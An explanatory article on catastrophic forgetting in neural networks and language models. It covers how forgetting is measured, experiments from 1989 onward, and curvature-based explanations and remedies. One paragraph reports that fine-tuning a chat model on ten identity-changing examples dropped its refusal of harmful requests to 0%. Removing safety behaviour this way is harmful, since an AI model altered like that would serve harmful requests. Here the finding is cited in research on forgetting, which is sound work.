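# Catastrophic Forgetting When a Trained Model Is Extended to a New Domain, and Joint Retraining as a Remedy

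## What happens when a trained model is taught a new domain

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose much of what it has learned when it trains on something new, often within a few rounds. Researchers first described it around 1989, in networks with a few thousand connections. It also affects language models with billions of connections, vision-language models (which take in images as well as text) and models that control robots. For example, a general language model trained further on hardware code may get better at writing that code but worse at answering science questions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage can extend to a model's robustness and safety behaviour.

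Catastrophic forgetting matters in practice because training takes a lot of computation. If a network could learn from new data alone without forgetting, an update would need only a fraction of the original computation. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) observe in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend instead to periodically retrain the entire network on all the old and new data.

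### How a model learns

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that rises as the network's outputs on a set of examples get worse. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. The loss depends only on the examples in the batch, so the loss on a batch of chemistry questions does not directly measure whether the step has made the network worse at French.

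A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is high when it gives the correct token a low probability. The model is also a policy, which is a rule $\pi$ that gives each input $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the outputs are actions. For example, a robot's policy might take a camera image and an instruction and give a distribution over arm movements.

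A domain is a family of tasks with its own distribution of inputs and its own standard of success, such as mathematics, code or one robot's tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues use "domain-incremental learning" more narrowly, for cases where the structure of the problem stays the same and only the context or the inputs change. Moving a language model from mathematics to code usually changes the structure of the problem as well as the inputs.

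Developers mostly teach a trained model a new domain in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on fixed example answers, which may come from people or from another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a reward, a number that scores an output, and trains the model on answers that it has produced itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. For one input $x$ and one answer $y$, they are

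$$\ell_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ drawn from } \pi_\beta$$

$$\ell_{\text{RL}} = -A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

Training lowers the average of these values over many inputs and answers. In SFT, the answers $y$ come from an outside source, $\pi_\beta$, and training makes all of them more probable. In RL, they come from $\pi$, the model being trained, so they are on-policy data. The advantage $A$ compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling the correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

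Either method changes the policy, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary for people who train language models, gives the formula for two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the old model chose between two answers with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time. The divergence is about 0.51 with the old model as $P$ and about 0.37 with the new model as $P$. The probabilities in $P$ weight the terms of the sum, so using the old model as $P$ gives a large value when the new model almost never gives an answer that the old one often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues and Marek and colleagues both use the old model as $P$.

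Training need not touch the original weights at all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes them and trains small matrices alongside them. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant of the method, writes the output of one layer as

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen matrix and $\theta_B$ and $\theta_A$ are the trained ones. If $\theta_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $\theta_B$ has 8 columns and $\theta_A$ has 8 rows, which makes 65,536 trained weights between them. Training usually starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so that the model's behaviour is at first unchanged. Once $\theta_B$ moves away from zero, though, the added term can alter the layer's output for old-domain inputs too. Frozen weights therefore do not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

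### Ways to add a domain

Suppose developers want a model that has learned domain A to handle domain B as well. Their options differ in the data they train on and the weights they start from, which may come from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

| Method | Data in the new stage | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | B only | Last checkpoint |
| Training with replay | B, plus some A data, stored or generated | Last checkpoint |
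| Joint retraining, continued | All of A and B | Last checkpoint |
| Joint retraining, from scratch | All of A and B | New random weights |

Sequential training takes the least compute and needs no access to the old data. Replay requires either stored old examples or a way to generate substitutes, and it becomes more like joint retraining as the share of old data grows. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) use "incremental joint" for joint training that continues from the previous stage's weights and "offline joint" for a single run from scratch on all the data at once. They distinguish the two because repeated training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Training from scratch avoids this loss but repeats all the earlier computation.

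A trivial solution is also available: train a separate specialist, a model for one domain only, and leave the old model unchanged. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this involves no forgetting when the system is always told which task it faces. But the number of models grows with the number of domains, and what one model learns cannot help another. Because specialists are an alternative to a single model, they are a useful baseline for joint training.

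Two research fields study these options. Multi-task learning, another name for joint training, presents all the domains together, typically in mixed batches. Continual learning presents domains in sequence, usually with little or no access to earlier data. Researchers impose this restriction because old data may be private or too large to store, and retraining on all of it may cost too much.

Joint training, sequential training and replay can use the same network and loss function, but they differ in how often they draw examples from each domain over the course of training. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a stream of training data in which each example comes from domain $t$ with some probability, and those probabilities may change as training goes on. Joint training keeps the probabilities fixed, perhaps at 50% for A and 50% for B. Sequential training starts with 100% A and later switches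 to 100% B. Replay also starts with 100% A, but after the switch it still draws some examples, say 10%, from A.

Continual learning researchers commonly use sequential training without any safeguard against forgetting as the lower reference point for a new method, and joint training as the upper one. A method that keeps no old data is therefore considered good if it performs nearly as well as joint training, which has access to all the data. This comparison gives little information about the resources each method needs, and a method that falls somewhat short may still be the better choice for a developer who has lost the old data or lacks the resources to use it.

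### The addition experiment of 1989

Researchers knew early on that new training would disturb what a model had already learned. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the disturbance might be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the disturbance could be severe.

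McCloskey and Cohen's network did single-digit arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who rebuilt it, describe 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). Three neighbouring units stood for each digit, so 3 and 4, for instance, shared two units. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set of sums, the network learned them all.

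They also tried a schedule meant to be closer to a child's lessons. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right.

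French contrasts this result with human forgetting in a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. Subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that task on a network, they again saw abrupt loss. The contrast with human memory led them to call the interference "catastrophic".

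Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the collapse but doubted that it was so general. They removed the sums that appeared in both sets, which left 16 problems in each. After one pass through the twos, the average number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6, and after five passes it fell to 2.8. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they trained the damaged network on the ones again, together with the threes, which it had never seen. Three passes of this refresh (a short return to an old domain after later training has damaged performance on it) raised accuracy on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

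The comparison with the threes weakens this seemingly strong evidence of hidden memory. Over the first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes as on the ones. It did better on the ones only over 25 passes, where the difference was statistically significant. Some trace of the ones had therefore survived, but much of the fast recovery may reflect how easy the problems were. French adds that later work found cases of forgetting that quick retraining could not reverse.

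In their other experiment, which is more relevant to joint retraining, Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced each new set of sums gradually while phasing out the older ones, so the network learned the twos mixed with ones, and the threes mixed with both. Each new set caused a small dip on the ones, followed by recovery. The network still answered 91% of the ones correctly 35 passes after it had last trained on a ones problem, by which point it had done 2,730 trials on other problems. This schedule, which fell between full joint training and strictly sequential training, prevented the collapse. However, the test was very small and the sums had a lot in common, and Hetherington and Seidenberg warned against drawing general principles from toy problems.

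### Four tasks in a small transformer

Marek and colleagues ran a modern counterpart with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, though theirs had only 2 million weights. It learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in sequence: addition, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and addition modulo 1000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. Each problem was a short string of tokens that began with the name of the task. For 347 + 589, the input was the word "add" and the digits of both numbers, and the correct output was 0936.

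With plain sequential training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely as the model learned each new one. Unclear questions cannot have caused this, since every problem named its task.

In a second run, Marek and colleagues added replay without storing any old examples. Before each new task they froze a copy of the current model and had it generate problems and answers from the tasks it already knew. Training then minimised a combined loss,

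$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}},$$

where the first term measures performance on the new task, the second measures performance on the generated examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old tasks count. The model learned all four tasks and kept them. The last stage was a fairly demanding test of the idea, because by then the original addition data was three stages in the past. The model's knowledge of addition had survived two rounds of training on its own imitations, and now had to supply the examples for another.

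The result also rules out lack of capacity as the reason the plain run lost the first three skills, since a network of the same size held all four at once. Van de Ven and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the finding that a network which forgets under sequential training can often learn both tasks when training interleaves them. Capacity may still be a limit for a larger model that has already absorbed as much as its weights can hold. The toy tasks also suit self-generated replay unusually well, since a few short formats cover everything the model has learned, whereas a general language model has to reproduce a far wider range of material.

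We still need to explain why training a model on sorting ruins its addition, even though no sorting example contradicts any sum. We also need to explain how old data prevents the damage, how much of it a model needs, and whether training on everything together works even better.

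## How forgetting is defined and measured

The simplest measure of forgetting is a model's score on a test of an old domain before it trains on a new one, minus its score on the same test afterwards. If a model solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems before training on code and 62% afterwards, forgetting is 8 percentage points.

With several domains there are more scores to compare. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on all $T$ tasks each time it finishes training on one of them. They write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and define backward transfer as

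$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

For every task except the last, the formula takes the score at the end of the sequence, subtracts the score just after the model learned that task, and averages the differences. A negative result means the model forgot on average, and a positive one means later training helped with earlier tasks.

### Four domains in sequence

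In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open language model on code, mathematics, question answering (QA) and creative writing, in that order. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has about 4 billion weights. They also trained a specialist for each domain from the original model. Bold marks the score on a domain just after the model was trained on that domain.

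| | Code | Mathematics | QA | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 | 53.96 |
| After code | **52.67** | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 | 63.90 |
| After mathematics | 50.69 | **66.49** | 60.52 | 81.44 | 64.79 |
| After QA | 50.99 | 59.90 | **62.34** | 81.79 | 63.76 |
| After creative writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | **86.52** | 64.25 |
| Four specialists | 52.67 | 66.84 | 63.31 | 86.24 | – |

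By the end of the sequence, code had fallen from 52.67 to 50.47 (−2.20) and mathematics from 66.49 to 57.66 (−8.83), while QA was unchanged at 62.34. Backward transfer, the average of these three changes, is about −3.7 points, less than half of the loss in mathematics. The final mathematics score is even below the 59.63 that the model had before its mathematics stage.

This loss barely shows in the average over all four domains, which fell by only half a point between the end of the mathematics stage and the end of the sequence because creative writing gained 5.1 points and QA gained 1.8. There is little reason to let these gains offset the loss, since the mathematics score measures success on competition problems, while the creative writing score is assigned by another language model.

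Ding and colleagues ran the sequence only once, so the 2-point fall in code could be noise. The fall in mathematics is four times as large. They also saw a smaller fall of the same kind when they trained a Phi model on mathematics and then QA.

Backward transfer also varies with the paper's definition. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code analysis, averages the change in each old task's score over every later stage instead of only the last. On the scores above, that gives −3.5. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025), on vision-language models, averages over all the tasks, including the final one, which no later training could have damaged. That would give −2.8. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final score on an old task from the model's best earlier score on it. The loss is again 3.7, but it would be larger if the mathematics stage had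 improved the model's coding score and a later stage had undone the gain. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when they have the same name.

### Gains that hide losses

Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single test. If training makes a model forget one historical date and learn another, its score on a history test stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's answers question by question. It defines forgetting, $F$, as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. It counts the opposite change separately, as backward transfer, so in its usage backward transfer is never negative.

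Guessing complicates the count, because most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice. Two models that guess at random on questions with two options would show 25% forgetting, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many changes guessing alone would produce. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky guess on average, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ owes a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of its answers to luck. A question goes from right to wrong by chance if the model guesses luckily before training and answers wrongly after it:

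$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}).$$

The correction for guessing subtracts the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance from $F$ and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose a model scores 70% both before and after training on questions with four options, but 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses made up 10% of the answers before training, and 30% of those would become errors by chance, which is 3% of all questions. The corrected figures are 12% lost and 12% gained, although average accuracy is unchanged.

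The formula assumes that a model's guesses before and after training are independent. But a fine-tuned model may well tend to guess the same answers as the original, in which case fewer answers change by chance and the correction removes too much. As a check, Harmon and colleagues counted only questions on which repeated runs of the same model agreed, and the results correlated closely with the corrected figures.

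They applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models and about 100 subdivisions of public benchmarks. Each pair was a released model and the checkpoint its developers started from. Some of the results appear below, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests.

| Kind of training | Resulting model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
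|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | LIMO v1 32B | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning about code, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
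| Reasoning about mathematics, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

An average can hide substantial forgetting. Llama 3.1's estimated knowledge rose slightly, from 54.5% to 55.1% of the questions, even though it lost an estimated 10.8% of the questions, about a fifth of its original total. Losses and gains varied by category. In multiple-choice mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, while in "culture" it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. The culture category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

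Harmon and colleagues call forgetting of 10% to 20% moderate and anything below that low. Most of the common training pipelines caused low or moderate forgetting, and larger models usually forgot less. After instruction tuning, for example, forgetting was 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter version. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the pipelines developers actually use cause far less forgetting than studies of continual learning suggest.

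The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a loose comparison between their measurements and the severity of forgetting in earlier papers, which used other models and tests. The comparison also covers only released models, and developers have good reason to discard a model that has forgotten too much. The last two rows of the table show that heavy training on a narrow domain can still cause severe forgetting, even in released models.

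### Other reasons for a low score

A model can do poorly on an old domain without having forgotten it. Negative transfer is the amount by which a jointly trained model scores below a specialist on the same domain. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on all four domains together, it scored 64.80 in mathematics, about 2 points below the specialist's 66.84. Mathematics problems were in the training data throughout, so the model may never have reached the specialist's level. Measuring forgetting requires comparing a model's score with its own earlier score instead of a specialist's.

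Overfitting occurs when a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new examples of the same kind. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results help separate this from forgetting. They trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence, each involving recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Final average accuracy fell from 53% with one pass through each task's data to 43% with five, and backward transfer worsened from −8 to −40 points. If the extra passes had caused overfitting, they should also have hurt a network trained on the same data in shuffled order, but that network improved from 83% to 89%.

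Loss of plasticity lowers a model's score on a new domain just after it trains on that domain. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares these scores with those of models trained on one task alone. In the four-domain sequence, the model scored 0.35 points below the specialist after its mathematics stage, 0.97 points below after QA, and 0.28 points above after creative writing. It was therefore still learning new domains about as well as a fresh copy of the original model would, even as it forgot mathematics.

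This comparison also helps identify models that forget little because they learned little, since a model that learns nothing from a new task can still show no forgetting in its backward transfer. In the digit experiment, separate small networks, one per task, forgot nothing but reached only 56% accuracy after one pass. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore report final accuracy alongside backward transfer.

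The hardest of these problems to separate from forgetting is a change in the form of the answers. Chen and colleagues call this "superficial forgetting", as opposed to "essential forgetting", in which the form is right but the content is wrong. In their example, a vision-language model learns to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. After training on tasks that require words, it may answer these questions with words instead. After training to locate objects in images, it may answer them with the coordinates of a box.

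In one experiment, a model trained in sequence on eight tasks ended with 2.95% accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model that picked letters at random would do much better, so ignorance of science cannot explain such a low score, and some of the loss must have been in the form of the answers. We can't tell from the score how much science the model still knew. A more lenient grader could accept the right word in place of the right letter, but it could not judge the model's knowledge of science from an answer that gave the coordinates of a box.

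Harmon and colleagues had the same problem with models specialised in code. Some of these models wrote a short program that stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it, and the automatic grader missed the answer. Forgetting looked severe when the models were given a plain question in chat format, but much milder when the prompt began with a few worked examples showing the expected form. Using a language model to find the answers in the output also reduced some extreme results, although the overall trends stayed the same.

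A shift in style can cause real errors as well as make them harder to measure. Liang and colleagues studied a simple mathematical model in which several outputs express the same correct answer, much as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. They proved that, under certain conditions, learning a teacher's preferred wording can make the model give wrong answers on a task it had mastered, even if the teacher is always right.

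### Lost ability and lost access

Sometimes the content of the answers is also wrong, yet a different prompt or a little retraining brings the ability back. In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan offered an explanation based on how a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary of this work, fine-tuning skews the inference but does not erase the underlying abilities. A prompt that points the model back to the right task may restore the old performance.

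In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used facts that a model could not work out for itself to test whether knowledge had survived. They trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

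They then took checkpoints from throughout this process, briefly retrained each one on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untouched half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final checkpoint. Since one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, the model must have kept most of the facts. This control is much better than the one in the 1989 addition experiments, where a network could also learn unfamiliar sums quickly. Zheng and colleagues call such a drop "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task.

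Their example from safety training is less convincing. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that changed the model's stated identity lowered the refusal rate to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. This does not show that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might learn afresh from ten examples.

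Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a transformer partly recovered forgotten facts without further training on them. They first trained it on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed early in this second stage, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then began a slow decline. No fact about A appeared in the training data after the first stage, so the recovered facts must have remained in the weights.

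To examine the collapse, Palit and colleagues looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each old fact $a$, they split the change in the logits since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all the facts in A of the same type, such as hometowns, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to that fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The new training had pushed all the answers towards B's lists at once, but at first it left the differences between individual facts about A mostly intact. Those differences shrank more slowly, and that loss was lasting.

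The recovery was less general in a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. When it trained on invented people with random attributes, its recall of real facts collapsed and then came back. When it trained on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never came back on their own. Palit and colleagues restored most of them by removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix, although this also lowered recall of the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, so it is unclear how common this kind of hidden knowledge is.

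Under the score-based definition, all these facts were forgotten, because the model stopped giving them in response to ordinary questions. This definition makes sense for a user, who gets a wrong answer whatever the weights may still contain. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also defines forgetting by behaviour, but uses changes in the learner's predictive distribution rather than accuracy. Its definition excludes stored information that has no influence on this distribution, such as saved examples that the learner never uses.

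The right repair depends on whether the model has lost the ability or still has it but cannot access it. A few examples or a small edit may restore access, but lost facts have to come from the old data or another source. The two cases cannot be distinguished from a single score. Recovery after retraining is also ambiguous, because the model may be learning the material again. In the four-domain sequence, for example, a short refresh raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. A useful control would be to give the same training to the checkpoint from just before the mathematics stage, which had a similar score of 59.63. If that checkpoint improved as quickly, the refresh would not be evidence that the skill had survived.

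## Why training on a new domain damages old ones

Whether a training step on a new domain harms an old one depends on the shape of the old domain's loss around the weights where the old training ended. The step is computed without the old domain's loss, but that alone does not explain why harm is so common, since such a step could just as well leave performance on the old domain unchanged or even improve it. In the four-domain sequence, for example, training on code raised the mathematics score.

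### The change in the old loss

Let $\theta$ be the weights after training on domain A, $L_A$ the loss on A, and $d$ the total change that training on domain B then makes to the weights. If $d$ is small, a standard approximation from calculus (the second-order Taylor expansion) gives the change in the old loss:

$$L_A(\theta + d) - L_A(\theta) \approx g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d.$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight. The first term multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and sums the results. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change as the weights change. The second term therefore measures curvature, or how sharply the old loss bends upwards in the direction of $d$.

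Training on A stops making progress where the slopes are close to zero. If it has got that far, the first term almost vanishes and the second decides the outcome:

$$L_A(\theta + d) - L_A(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|d\|^2\,\kappa(d), \qquad \kappa(d) = \frac{d^\top H d}{\|d\|^2}.$$

Here $\|d\|$ is the distance the weights have moved and $\kappa(d)$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction they moved. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.001 in another. A move of length 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.05 in the first direction and 0.000005 in the second. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, wrote forgetting in this form and added that $\kappa(d)$ cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

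At a minimum of the old loss, the curvature is not negative in any direction, so under this approximation every move either raises the old loss or, in a flat direction, leaves it unchanged. Training on sorting can therefore ruin addition by moving weights that addition also depends on, even though no sorting example contradicts a sum. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) similarly proves that, over a sequence of tasks, a model avoids forgetting only by moving in directions in which the old losses are flat, provided the approximation is accurate and training on each task ends at a minimum.

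Real training may not meet these conditions. The weights may move too far for the approximation to hold, and developers often stop training a language model before its loss has reached a minimum. Ding and colleagues derive an exact version that keeps the gradient term and replaces $H$ with an average over the straight line from the old weights to the new ones:

$$L_A(\theta + d) - L_A(\theta) = g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top \bar{H} d, \qquad \bar{H} = 2\int_0^1 (1-s)\, H(\theta + s d)\, ds.$$

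The factor $(1-s)$ gives more weight to the curvature near the starting point. Even when the gradient is small, the first term can be larger than the curvature term if the weights move only a little, because the first term grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the curvature term grows roughly with the square of that distance.

### An example with two weights

A model with two weights, $x$ and $z$, can show how old data prevents the damage. Let the old loss be $5x^2$ and the new loss be $\tfrac12(x+z-1)^2$. The old loss is minimized when $x = 0$, whatever the value of $z$, and the new loss is minimized when $x + z = 1$. Training on the old domain has ended at $(0, 0)$, where the old loss is zero and the new loss is 0.5.

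The new loss has the same slope in both weights, so descent on it alone moves them equally and ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The new loss is then zero, but the old loss has risen to $5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The formula gives the same figure because the old loss has a curvature of 10 in $x$ and 0 in $z$, so $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses takes the same first step, because the old loss has no slope at $(0, 0)$. With a step size of 0.1, both methods move to $(0.1, 0.1)$. There the slope in $x$ is 1 for the old loss and −0.8 for the new one. These add up to 0.2, so $x$ moves back towards zero while $z$ keeps rising. The next two points are $(0.08, 0.18)$ and $(0.074, 0.254)$, and the path eventually reaches $(0, 1)$, where both losses are zero.

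Old data has the same effect in a large model. When the weights move by $d$ from a minimum of the old loss, the gradient of that loss is approximately $Hd$. The gradient is almost zero at first and grows as the weights move, fastest in the directions where the old loss is most curved. Training on the new domain can still move the weights freely in flat directions, such as $z$ in the example.

Without $z$, the new loss is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. The old loss is lowest at $x=0$ and the new loss at $x=1$, so no value of $x$ minimizes both. Their sum is lowest at $x=1/11$.

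| Model | Training loss | End point | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights | New only | $x=0.5,\ z=0.5$ | 1.25 | 0 |
| Two weights | Old + new | $x=0,\ z=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| One weight | New only | $x=1$ | 5 | 0 |
| One weight | Old + new | $x=1/11$ | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Reweighting the losses does not solve the problem in the one-weight model. If the new loss counts ten times as much as the old one, the best setting is $x=0.5$, which lowers the new loss to 0.125 but raises the old loss to 1.25.

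In the two-weight model, the interference is avoidable because a good solution for both domains exists, but training on the new domain alone misses it. The one-weight model lacks the capacity to fit both. If a network of the same size can hold all the domains at once, as with the small transformer that learned four tasks, lack of capacity cannot explain the forgetting. Joint training ended with a mathematics score about 7 points higher than the four-domain sequence did, so most of the mathematics loss in that sequence was avoidable. A poor joint result is harder to interpret, because joint training can also fail for reasons other than lack of capacity.

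### Curvature in real networks

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another, and compared the rise in loss on the first task with the rise that each term of the approximation predicted. The gradient term accounted for little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature term predicted the rise well, especially early in training on the second task. Random changes to the weights did almost no damage.

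Random changes to a trained network's weights are harmless because the loss usually curves sharply along only a few directions and is nearly flat along millions of others. Peng and colleagues found that training on a new task changes the weights disproportionately along those few directions, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested treating the change as random, in which case it would mostly miss them. The 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature contained nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length. As a result, the old loss was on the order of a thousand times more curved along the update than along an average direction.

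Task similarity cannot fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights learned on the first task. After training, each layer's weight matrix passes on signals strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Every weight affects the output through these same matrices, whichever task the input comes from. The old loss is therefore most sensitive to changes in a small set of directions, and the gradients of the new loss fall largely within the same set. They proved this for the first step of new training in a simplified network whose layers only multiply by matrices. The effect was minimal with one layer and grew as they added more. They also observed the alignment in ordinary networks, but their proof of its cause does not cover those networks.

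If curvature causes forgetting, then finding a flatter solution to the first task should reduce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared two ways of training a small network on two versions of a digit-recognition task, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. One used techniques that tend to produce flatter solutions, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a learning rate that starts high and then decays. These techniques cut forgetting by about 75% when used on the first task alone, 36% when used on the second alone, and 92% when used on both. They also tend to keep the weights small, which reduces the distance between the two solutions, so the gain may not come from curvature alone.

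Some of the evidence from language models is only correlational. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) estimated the largest curvature of the loss after a first round of fine-tuning, then measured how much the model forgot in a second. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting between tasks ($R^2 = 0.85$). But tasks that lead to sharper minima may also differ in other ways, such as the style of their answers or how well the model already knew the material. Each curvature estimate also used only 50 training examples.

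Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, went further by deliberately changing the curvature. They pretrained small language models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They then fine-tuned these models and ordinary ones on code until both reached the same loss on the new data. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after SAM.

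SAM also reduced forgetting when Watts and colleagues used it only in a late stage of training an existing model with a billion weights. Forgetting fell by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and by 35% after fine-tuning on instruction following, but it did not fall after fine-tuning on music data. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model had a slightly lower average benchmark score than the model trained without SAM (42.9 versus 43.2), so a stronger starting point does not explain why it forgot less.

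In the small models, SAM lowered the curvature of the old loss along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, as expected. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking models by how much they will forget than for predicting the amount. SAM may change a model in ways other than curvature, but the experiment is still much stronger evidence than a correlation across tasks.

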